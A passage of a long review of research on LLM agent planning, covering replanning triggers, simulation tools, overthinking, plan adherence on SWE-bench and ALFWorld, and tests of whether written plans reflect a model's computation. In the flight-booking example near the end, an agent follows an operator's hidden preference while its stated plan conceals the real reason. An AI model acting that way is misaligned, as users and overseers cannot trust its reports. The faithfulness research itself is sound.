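An agent on a fixed schedule replans whether or not it has learned anything new. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replans only when its observations contradict its beliefs. In one setting, it replanned 2.0 times per episode and earned an average reward of 1,533. With replanning every ten steps, the agent replanned 43 times and earned 1,490. When a separate language model decided whether to replan, the agent replanned 119 times and earned 1,480. Some other triggers led to higher rewards in particular settings, but none did so consistently. Most of the additional replans therefore seem to have been wasted.

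When the agent does have new information, revising the plan can make it more useful even if it doesn't look better. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents rewrote their plans after exploring. For plans in ordinary language, perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, and the new plans contained more surplus steps, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. Balepur and colleagues likewise found that people's preferences were a poor guide to which plans were useful.

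### Training a model to choose when to plan

When Paglieri and colleagues prompted models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or not at all. The team therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. In the first, one copy learned to imitate the plans and actions from 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. A second copy learned the same actions with the plans deleted. Each copy then played the game itself and learned from its rewards through PPO.

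After imitation alone, the copy trained with plans scored 0.343 and the copy trained without them scored 0.286. Both had imitated the same actions, so the plans must have made the difference. They may have guided the small model's play, but they may also have given it more of the large model's knowledge to learn from. Reinforcement learning widened the gap to 0.387 against 0.298. The imitation stage was essential, since a model that skipped it did worse with plans than without and wrote almost 11,000 tokens per game. The fully trained 8B model slightly outscored the best 70B agent with 85% fewer tokens, although the larger model had received no training on the game.

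The formal training objective subtracts a penalty for each plan in proportion to its length. In practice, early attempts to penalise frequent planning and long responses often led agents to stop planning entirely, so Paglieri and colleagues removed those penalties. In a separate experiment, they subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 from the reward for each planning token. The agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed.

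Paglieri and colleagues suggest that agents gradually absorb planning into their weights and then need fewer written plans. If so, some of the gap between 0.387 and 0.298 comes from training with plans rather than from the plans the trained agent writes. Blocking the trained agent from writing plans would show how much it still relies on them.

None of these experiments measures the planning advantage at an individual step, but *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It saves an agent's exact state and has the agent complete the task twice from there, once with a short reasoning allowance for the next step and once with a long one. Everything else about the agent stays the same, so the difference in the final result estimates the effect of the extra reasoning. Each version runs only once, so a single comparison is noisy. The comparison also tests the length of reasoning rather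 than the presence of a plan.

A small controller learns to predict this difference from what the agent can see, then subtracts a penalty for using up budget that later steps may need. On 126 programming problems, an agent using Gemma 4 31B solved 68.3% with short reasoning throughout and 73.0% with long reasoning throughout. With the controller, it solved 73.8% and used about half as many tokens as with long reasoning. Shuffling the training targets between states lowered the controller's score by 7.9 points, so it had learned something about when reasoning helps. But on questions that the agent answered from a running summary of its memory, long reasoning throughout did better than the controller, scoring 83.9% against 81.3%.

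Reasoning from an earlier step can also make new reasoning unnecessary. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, deleted all the reasoning after a chosen turn, and tested whether the model would still choose the same actions. The remaining reasoning was enough for anywhere from one to several further actions. They then trained the model to skip reasoning wherever deleting it had little effect on the probability of the current and later actions. Compared with ordinary training, this cut reasoning tokens by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks, with comparable success. An untrained version of ReAct that reasoned less often used only 4% fewer tokens than standard ReAct on a set of science tasks, and used more on a search benchmark.

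### Simulating an action before taking it

A plan lists the actions an agent will take, and a simulation predicts their results. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that read both images and text call a simulator as a tool. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, find their way around an indoor scene, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so inaccurate predictions are unlikely to explain the results.

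On each turn, the agent either took a real action or simulated one, and either way the outcome went into its context. In the three conditions, the prompt did not mention the simulator, offered it as an option, or told the agent to simulate actions before taking them. The table shows how many episodes included at least one simulation when simulating was optional, and the success rate in each condition.

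| Model | Used simulator when optional | Success without it | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
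| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Qian and colleagues' headline finding, that some agents call the simulator less than 1% of the time, comes from a separate test in which agents answered questions about images and the simulator was a video generator. In the agent tasks above, every model used the simulator more than 1% of the time. Offering it still lowered the success rate of six models and raised that of only two, by one or two points. Requiring it lowered the average for all nine. The effect varied by task, however. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89% when simulation was optional and to 91% when it was required.

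To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare runs with and without the simulator and label the main reason for each difference. Its labels matched human labels in 82% of 60 cases. In the agent tasks, agents commonly repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress. Some misread the predicted outcome or lost sight of the goal. In the image questions, agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made, and a vague request could produce an image that seemed to support a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

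The forced condition may exaggerate the harm. Each episode had a limit of 15 turns, and simulations appear to have counted towards it. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini made an average of 12.3 simulator calls per episode, and its episodes averaged 14.4 turns, which would leave only about two turns for real actions. Qian and colleagues' averages show episodes three to six turns longer in the forced condition for every model, although they report no meaningful difference in length between conditions. Separate limits for simulated and real turns would show how much of the drop in performance comes from using foresight badly and how much from running out of turns.

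Agents that called the simulator more often also succeeded less, but difficult episodes could cause both the extra calls and the failures. A model that simulates user replies can misuse an accurate prediction, and it can also predict wrongly because it cannot copy the user the way the experiment copied the environment.

### Reasoning instead of checking

An agent can also waste computation by reasoning about something it could look up. In the flight example, it might write a thousand tokens about whether the change fee applies when one lookup of the fare rules would answer the question.

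*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples in which an agent failed with explicit thinking but succeeded without it. In some, the agent worked through a calculation in its thinking and never called the code tool it needed. In others, it settled on a likely answer and changed a neutral search query into one meant to confirm that answer. It also sometimes assumed that an online document was inaccessible and didn't try to open it. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

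In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure overthinking in 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should seek feedback from its environment. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored each run from 0 to 10 without access to the run's outcome. The scores were based on three behaviors: planning endlessly with little action, issuing several dependent actions without waiting for results, and giving up on the basis of a prediction.

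Models with higher overthinking scores resolved fewer issues. Among reasoning models, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point. This does not show that overthinking caused the failures. Weaker models may both overthink and fail because they do not understand the code, and giving up early raises an agent's score while almost guaranteeing failure.

Models trained to reason had higher average overthinking scores than other models (3.5 compared with 2.2), but more reasoning did not by itself raise the score. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly lower for overthinking at high reasoning effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8), and resolved more issues (29.1% compared with 21.0%). DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored similarly to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. When o1 could call tools through its built-in format instead of describing the calls in text,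 its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and its success rate rose to 47.7%.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones vary in their behavior. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the only two models that gained from optional simulation were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both trained to reason, yet GPT-5-mini lost 25 points when simulation was compulsory. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on AppWorld, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 91.1% of tasks with an average of about 1,000 reasoning tokens, while GLM-5.3 used about 17,000 and succeeded on 77.6%, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

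## Whether agents carry out the plans they are given or write

Most of the experiments so far compared agents with and without plans, but did not check whether the agents followed them. Usually nothing forces an agent to follow a plan, because the plan is only text in its context. Two large studies from 2026 compare plans with the agents' later actions, one using a plan from the scaffold's designers and the other using plans that the agents wrote.

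### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues studied SWE-agent, a scaffold in which a model repairs software faults reported on GitHub, in *From Plan to Action* (2026). SWE-agent's system prompt contains a plan with four phases: navigate the code to find the fault (N), reproduce the fault with a new test (R), patch the code (P), and validate the patch with tests (V). The scaffold's designers wrote this plan, and it is the same for every issue. The study therefore measures how well agents follow an instruction, which may differ from how well they follow their own plans.

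A program assigns each action to a phase. Opening a file counts as navigation, and editing the application counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first patch and as validation after it. Running the repository's existing tests is not part of the standard plan.

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of phases, and *S* the set of phases that occur in the run. Three scores compare the run with the plan:

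- Phase compliance is |Φ ∩ *S*| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that occur at all.
- Order compliance is *L* / *m*, where *L* is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order.
- Phase fidelity is |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *S*|, which falls when the run includes kinds of action that the plan does not.

The overall score is their geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

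In one run, the agent wrote a test at step 1, first opened the relevant files at step 5, edited the code at step 8 and validated the edit at step 10. The first occurrences of N, R, P and V are therefore at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence within that list has three steps (such as 1, 8 and 10), so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occur and nothing falls outside the plan, so the other two scores are 1. The overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. The agent still failed to fix the issue, and it had to keep changing its test because it had written the test before looking at the code.

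In another run, the agent navigated, patched and submitted. Its phase and order compliance are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its combined score is about 0.63. A skipped phase lowers two of the scores, while a phase out of order lowers only one. Because the scores use only the first occurrence of each phase, an agent that runs one trivial test gets the same credit as one that tests thoroughly. A high score means that the run roughly followed the plan, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent carried out each phase.

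The program's labels are reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program.

### A plan written by the scaffold's designers

Liu and colleagues collected 21,120 runs with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model built for coding. The main results come from 497 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents worked under the standard plan and the seven variations in the table.

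| Change to the standard plan | Effect on behavior | Effect on issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept much of the standard workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched | Fewer for all four models, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some faults | Fewer for all four |
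| Validation removed | Agents still ran some validation tests | Large drop for GPT-5 mini, slight drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Devstral-small navigated first anyway | Small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, a larger one for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change for three models | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
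| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often complied; Devstral-small still reproduced first | DeepSeek-V3 rose from 191 to 196; Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell moderately |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed similar for the others | More for all four |

The standard plan helped even the DeepSeek models, which often skipped parts of it. Without the plan, they tended to submit a patch early. A plan can therefore influence an agent that does not follow it closely, perhaps by reminding the model that there is more to do than edit the code.

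Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. The best support comes from Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. With no plan, they reproduced faults more consistently than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase, and their success fell only slightly. The incomplete plan seems to have suppressed a useful habit. DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence because its failures in these settings may have more to do with formatting than with planning. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, many of which ended early. It made the same error in 413 runs when the only change was a request for a summary at the end. The conclusion rests only on plans with a phase removed, so it does not show what happens when a plan contains false information about the code.

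Under the standard plan, successful runs were more compliant than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but there was no statistically significant difference for DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5 mini. The differences do not show that compliance led to success, because an agent that breaks down early both misses later phases of the plan and fails to fix the issue.

Agents' results also vary from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, then repeated their comparisons on only the issues where each model's result had been the same every time. DeepSeek-V3's small gain from the reordered plan disappeared (38.3% success under the standard plan and 38.0% under the reordered one), but the benefit of reminders remained.

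It is less clear why reminders help. If they worked by making agents follow the plan, compliance should have risen along with success, but it did so only for DeepSeek-V3. Devstral-small's compliance had little room to rise, since it already went through nearly all the phases in order. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders keep agents from drifting into irrelevant parts of the codebase. The compliance scores would not reflect such a change, because opening a file counts as navigation whether or not the file is relevant. The study had no control in which the scaffold repeated something else, such as the issue description, so the effect of the plan's content cannot be separated from that of a regular prompt to return to the task.

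The same experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with training data, gave compliance scores that were 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular kept navigating and patching without reaching validation. But the models resolved very few of the 266 Python issues, so the analysis used only the 31 that at least one model had resolved under the standard plan. The 13% is a rough estimate because it rests on so few issues, chosen in this way.

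### Plans that the agent writes itself

In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, reported a similar test of plans that agents had written themselves. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. Each model worked under three conditions:

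- In Flat ReAct, the agent has no written plan and chooses one action at a time.
- In Plan+ReAct, the model chooses a kind of plan and writes one, and the same ReAct loop receives it as text.
- In Planning-as-Routing, the model chooses a kind of plan, and a program sends the task to an executor built for that kind.

The model can choose from four kinds of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan can change after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and smaller subtasks, which a coordinating model assigns to workers. In a search plan, the model writes up to four alternative plans, the executor tries each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best run without knowing which ones succeeded.

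A program measures adherence in Plan+ReAct by removing any plan steps that do not describe an action and trying to match the rest to what the agent did. A run passes only if every remaining step has a match and the matches come in the planned order, though the agent may take extra actions in between. One ALFWorld plan had six steps: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, which the rule permits. If it had skipped any of the six steps, the run would have failed, whereas Liu and colleagues' scores give partial credit.

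The table shows the percentage of Plan+ReAct runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract reports adherence of 22–45% across three benchmarks. That range leaves out WebArena, where adherence was mostly higher, and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified falls below it. Across all models and benchmarks, adherence ranges from about 12% to 68%. Oota and colleagues treat WebArena as a special case with short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But their detailed results give averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, no shorter than on Mind2Web or SWE-bench Verified, so plan length does not justify leaving WebArena out.

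Within each benchmark, adherence fell as plans got longer. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek passed with 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, and 10% with eight to ten. The all-or-nothing rule explains part of this fall. If an agent carries out each step with probability *q*, regardless of the other steps, it completes a plan of *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.8, that probability is 41% for four steps, 21% for seven and 11% for ten. DeepSeek's results are close to this pattern, so it may have been about as reliable on each step of a long plan as on each step of a short one.

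Gemma's results on ALFWorld fell much faster, from 49.6% for plans with four or five steps to 4.8% for plans with six or seven. If the rate per step had stayed constant, the second figure would have been about 36%. Gemma's longer plans were often hierarchical, and the ReAct loop preserved only 0.8% of the model's hierarchical plans, compared with 49.4% of its sequential ones. Longer plans also tend to go with harder tasks, and every run had a limit of 24 actions. The results do not separate the effect of plan length from the effects of these other factors.

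The pass rates are also uncertain because people disagree about what it means to follow a plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each of them. Small differences between models in the table therefore mean little.

### What happens when the scaffold enforces the plan

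Oota and colleagues report that DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.48 with a text-only plan (Plan+ReAct) to 0.92 with the best of the executors, each built for one kind of plan. In the same comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 0.36 to 0.44. The next table adds the agent with no plan, and a control in which that agent made three separate attempts and a judge picked one. The control did not include Gemma.

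| Benchmark and model | No plan | No plan, three attempts | Plan as text | Executor the model chose | Best single executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 66.4% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2% | – | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
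| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | 17.9% | 30.4% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma | 12.7% | – | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 45.2% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 40.4% | 57.7% (search) |
| WebArena, Gemma | 31.8% | – | 30.4% | 43.2% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |

Giving the ReAct loop a plan as text made little difference, and on SWE-bench Verified it lowered DeepSeek's success by 2.4 points. The rise from 36% to 44% is measured from that lower score, so it makes the benefit look larger than it is. The gain over no plan is 5.8 points, and it depends on knowing afterwards which of the four executors did best. When the model chose the kind of plan itself, the gain over no plan was 3.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 28 points on ALFWorld.

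The search executor also has an advantage because it tries an average of 3.35 plans per task. On ALFWorld, extra attempts explain only a small part of DeepSeek's gain. DeepSeek solved 60.0% of tasks in at least one of three attempts without a plan, compared with 91.8% with search. Extra attempts explain more of Qwen's gain, since it solved 75.8% of tasks in at least one of three attempts without a plan, compared with 79.6% with search. On SWE-bench Verified, three attempts without a plan did about as well as the executors that the models chose, but the hierarchical executor was still about three points better for both models.

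The hierarchical executor uses more model calls to divide up the task and coordinate the workers, though it does not get three fresh attempts. Oota and colleagues report that the hierarchical and search conditions generally used more tokens and calls than the others. They argue that the extra computation alone does not explain the gains, because search did better than hierarchical planning on ALFWorld with fewer tokens, for both DeepSeek and Qwen. This shows that more tokens do not guarantee more success, but no condition tested how well an agent without a plan would do with the same number of tokens and calls.

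The predefined executor is a better test of adherence because it makes one attempt with one plan that it cannot change. On ALFWorld, it solved 55.6% of tasks with DeepSeek, compared with 48.0% when the plan was only text. With Qwen, the two results were almost equal, and with Gemma, success rose from 15.3% to 51.5%. On WebArena, DeepSeek's success fell from 47.2% to 37.2%. Even this comparison is not exact, because the plans differed between the two conditions. Still, making an agent follow its plan helped in some cases and hurt in others. The executors with the largest gains also divided up the work or tried several plans, so the rise from 0.48 to 0.92 does not measure the effect of adherence alone.

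An executor can also keep the steps in order without completing them. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 parts, of which the agent completed 2.0 within its limit. It completed the whole plan on only 0.5% of tasks, yet it fixed more issues than any other executor. Either many of the parts were unnecessary, or the workers did much of the later work while still on the first parts.

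The models were poor at choosing a kind of plan to suit the task. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it had chosen each kind, expected success stayed about the same. Letting the model reason before it chose did not reliably help, but giving it eight worked examples helped in most cases. The largest gain was for DeepSeek on ALFWorld, from 65.6% to 81.2%.

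Choosing a better executor for each task might not help much, however, because the apparent advantage may come mostly from having several chances to succeed. Picking an executor already known to have solved each ALFWorld task would have given DeepSeek a 95.3% success rate. Running the search executor three times and counting any success gave 97.8%.

### Why plans lapse

One possible reason is that the model recalls the plan less reliably as the context grows. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers, says that a model's accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens increases. In a long coding task, the context fills with file contents, error messages and earlier actions as well as the plan. The benefit of repeating SWE-agent's plan every five steps is consistent with this explanation.

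Differences between models need an explanation other than a full context. Devstral-small had by far the longest and most complex runs in Liu and colleagues' study, yet it followed the phases and their order most closely. The DeepSeek models had much shorter runs and skipped more phases. Longer runs give an agent more chances to reach every phase, and scores based on first occurrences may not show when an agent loses track of the plan later. But when a model skips reproduction in a short run, a full context is probably not the reason.

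Trained habits are a more likely cause in such cases. Devstral-small went through most of the standard phases even without a plan, and it kept reproducing faults before patching them even when the plan reversed that order. A model may have learned this workflow from examples of software repair, and the habit can be stronger than an instruction in the prompt. Habits also make high compliance harder to interpret, since a model that would have followed the same steps without the plan still scores as fully compliant. Experiments on the model's hidden states test more directly whether the plan influenced the action.

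A plan written only in private reasoning can also disappear from the context. This happens between user turns with gpt-oss and some other systems. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows a conversation in which the system carries over the inputs and outputs of each step but discards the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the same practice for the older models o3 and o4-mini. As with gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to keep the reasoning in the context during a series of tool calls.

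According to Anthropic's documentation, also from June 2026, the system removes reasoning from earlier turns for all Haiku models and for older Opus and Sonnet models. It keeps that reasoning by default for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later Opus and Sonnet models, and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers can override these defaults. While the model is using tools, they have to return its reasoning unchanged along with the tool results. According to an Anthropic support notice, if a developer changes earlier messages, some accounts get an error unless they drop the affected reasoning, and the model then no longer receives it.

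Deleting reasoning between turns matters most when an agent stops to ask the user something. In the flight example, the agent might offer the 11:40 flight and plan in its reasoning to look at Saturday mornings if the traveller says no. If the system deletes that reasoning before the traveller replies, the model can see its offer but not its plan, and it might not come up with the same idea again. Writing the plan in the visible message or saving it with a planning tool avoids the problem.

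Both scaffolds gave the plan to the model outside its private reasoning, so deletion does not explain the lapses in the two studies. By default, though, Oota and colleagues did not return the model's earlier reasoning to it. The agent could read the plan and its past actions, but not its earlier thoughts about which step it had reached or why it had changed course, so it may have lost its place more easily. Running the same tasks with the earlier reasoning kept in the context would show how much its absence matters.

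### When an agent should depart from its plan

A plan written before the agent has seen any results may contain steps that prove useless or harmful. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault on easier issues, where the description probably gave enough information to find it, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. On average, it also followed the plan slightly more closely in failed runs than in successful ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

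Without a plan, each model in Liu and colleagues' study also resolved some issues that it had not resolved with the standard plan, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. After the researchers excluded issues where the results varied between runs, 4 to 16 remained per model. In the cases they examined, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. A good agent would have kept the plan's aim of confirming the issue, but questioned the test after several patches had failed.

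In a simpler case from the ALFWorld runs, an agent had to heat a tomato. Its search plan had one route in case the tomato was in the fridge and another in case it was on the countertop. In the Plan+ReAct loop, the agent opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop. To complete every step of both routes, it would have had to take a tomato from the fridge too. Oota and colleagues say their test of step order does not really apply to search plans, although they report pass rates for them. Few of the plans were search plans, so they had little effect on the overall rates.

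Whether an agent is justified in departing from its plan depends on what it knew at the time. The flight agent's plan includes looking up the fare rules to find the change fee. If the search tool has already shown the fee, skipping the lookup saves time. If it has not, skipping the lookup could cost the traveller €95 when they allowed only €80. Both adherence measures would treat the two cases alike. The agent can change its own steps for finding a flight when it learns something new, but it needs the traveller's permission to spend more than €80.

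In Oota and colleagues' separate measure, a model judges how much of a plan the agent completed. If the agent explicitly revises its plan, the judge uses the revised version, so the measure can distinguish a deliberate change from a lapse. Writing a new plan for every small change, however, would have the same drawbacks as frequent replanning. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a warning sign that can trigger a reminder or a revision, and advise against simply maximising it. The same concern applies to PilotRL, which rewarded its agents for close adherence in the first stage of training. This could teach a model to continue with a plan after the results have shown it to be wrong.

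### What contamination means for the coding results

An OpenAI audit from February 2026, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that several frontier models had seen SWE-bench Verified problems or solutions in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding ability. Liu and colleagues did not test which issues their own four models had seen.

A model that has memorized the correct patch from its training data does not need to find the fault, reproduce it or check the fix. This contamination can make skipping those phases look harmless, and make a plan look less useful than it would be on a new problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that contamination explains some of the fixes that succeeded only without a plan. They also consider it a possible reason why Devstral-small could write correct patches without validating them.

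Contamination can raise compliance too. If the training data included successful runs on these issues, the model may have learned the standard workflow along with the solutions. The lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro fits this explanation, but its issues are also harder, which leaves an agent fewer steps for validation. The results on the 31 issues cannot distinguish between these two causes.

Comparisons between plan settings are still useful, because each model was tested on the same issues in every setting. A memorised patch would help with or without a plan, so contamination is more likely to distort the size of a difference than to create one. This also applies to DeepSeek's rise from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. A better test would use issues that were published after the models were trained and that match the older ones in difficulty.

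## Whether the written plan reflects the model's computation

An agent can carry out every step of its plan even if the plan caused none of them. Oota and colleagues found that agents followed their own plans in about 12% to 68% of runs. This measure only compares a plan with the actions that follow it, so it doesn't show whether the written plan affects the model's later computation or whether the plan describes what had already determined the actions.

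Suppose the flight agent planned to compare total prices and take the earliest flight within €80, and it then does this and books the 11:40 for €75. If the model had learned this routine in training, it might have taken the same steps with the plan deleted. In that case, the agent's actions would have matched the plan exactly even though the plan had no effect on them.

Suppose the airline's instructions ask agents to fill the 11:40, and the model had selected that flight before it wrote anything about prices. The agent still follows its plan exactly, but the plan leaves out the reason for the booking. With a €35 fee, nobody could tell, because the price comparison also leads to the 11:40. With a €15 fee, the 7:10 would cost €75 and the plan would lead to that flight, so an agent that still booked the 11:40 would probably have had another reason.

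A plan can affect a model's later steps without reporting the real reason for its choice. For example, the model may follow a plan to compare prices simply because the plan is in its context. Researchers can test this effect by removing or changing the plan and observing the later steps. Testing whether the plan reports the real reason takes a different experiment, because researchers have to find out what the model's computation had already determined before it wrote the plan.

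### Replaying a run without its plan

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested how a plan affects the model's hidden states. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B as a ReAct agent on 80 ALFWorld tasks. Before the agent's second action, the scaffold prompted it for a step-by-step plan, and both the prompt and the plan stayed in the context. They then replayed each run with the same thoughts, actions and results, but without the prompt and plan. They call this method replay pairing.

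At each step, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its next response. If **h**_A is the hidden state with the plan exchange and **h**_B the one without it, the contrast between them is

contrast = 1 − cos(**h**_A, **h**_B).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a contrast of 0 means that the plan exchange did not change the direction of the hidden state. The contrast grows as the angle between them increases.

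Before the plan, the two histories were identical and the contrast was practically zero. It averaged 0.453 across 15 layers of the model at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar fall on 20 tasks, from 0.382 to 0.068. In the larger model, the contrast fell by about the same amount in all six types of household task.

In Qwen3-32B, which reasons before each action, the contrast instead grew over the run, reaching about 0.13 at the latest steps measured. This exploratory test covered only 15 tasks, with longer runs than the Llama tests. Llama's contrast at the second action was also close to 0.13, so the models may differ less in how much the plan exchange matters later in a run than their opposite trends suggest.

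The sharp fall in Llama does not show that the model stopped using its plan. The history with the plan contains an extra request and answer, which make it longer and shift the positions of later tokens. The model has just read that exchange when it chooses the first action, but by the second, both histories end with the same action and result. An unrelated exchange, such as one about the weather, might produce a similar fall. Mehta and Datta name controls, such as filler of the same length or a shuffled plan, that could separate the effect of the plan's content from the effect of having an extra exchange, but they did not run them.

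The history meant to omit the plan can also contain parts of it. After the first action, both histories include thoughts that the agent wrote with the plan in view. If one of these thoughts is "next I clean the mug, then take it to the coffee machine", both histories contain part of the plan. The contrast between them then shrinks, even if the plan still guides the agent. This problem is larger in models that restate the plan in their private reasoning. Deleting that reasoning from only one history makes the two differ before the plan is written, so a fair test has to edit both in the same way.

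Mehta and Datta also discarded what the model wrote when given the history without the plan. Comparing that output with the agent's real action at each step would have shown how often the plan exchange changed the action. Hidden states cannot show this, because the size of the contrast between them does not reliably indicate whether the action changed.

In 31 runs in which the agent later departed from its plan, the contrast first fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the departure. This does not establish that the drop is an early warning, because the contrast tended to fall anyway and the analysis did not include runs in which the agent kept to its plan. Mehta and Datta present the drop only as a retrospective diagnostic.

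### Dropping old messages but keeping the plan

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta shortened the agent's history, as many scaffolds do on long tasks. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four policies. With its full history, it succeeded in 56.7% of runs. When the scaffold kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, the success rate fell to 22.0%. The rate was 20.7% when the scaffold also kept the plan exchange, and 24.7% when it added reminders of the plan at moments a probe selected.

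These results do not isolate the plan's effect, because the scaffold also dropped old actions and observations. Without them, the agent may have no record of which cupboards it has opened or where it saw the mug. The plan cannot supply this information, since the agent wrote it before its second action. Measuring the plan's contribution would require a condition that removes only the plan and keeps the rest of the history. The policies also left the model with different amounts of text. Mehta and Datta could not estimate the uncertainty because they no longer had the results for individual tasks. The difference of 1.3 points between keeping the plan and dropping it corresponds to two runs out of 150.

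In another test on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the context changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that repeating SWE-agent's plan every five steps helped all four of their models. Reminders may be more useful in software repair because it produces far more text than a short household game, but neither study tested this explanation.

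### Changing what the model has written

Researchers can also test the effect of written reasoning by editing it before the model answers or acts. Lanham and colleagues did much to establish this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Alongside filler, they used three other kinds of edit, each of which tests something different:

- Truncation cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the rest of the text.
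- An added mistake shows whether the model relies on a particular step. If the answer stays the same, the model either ignored the step or corrected it.
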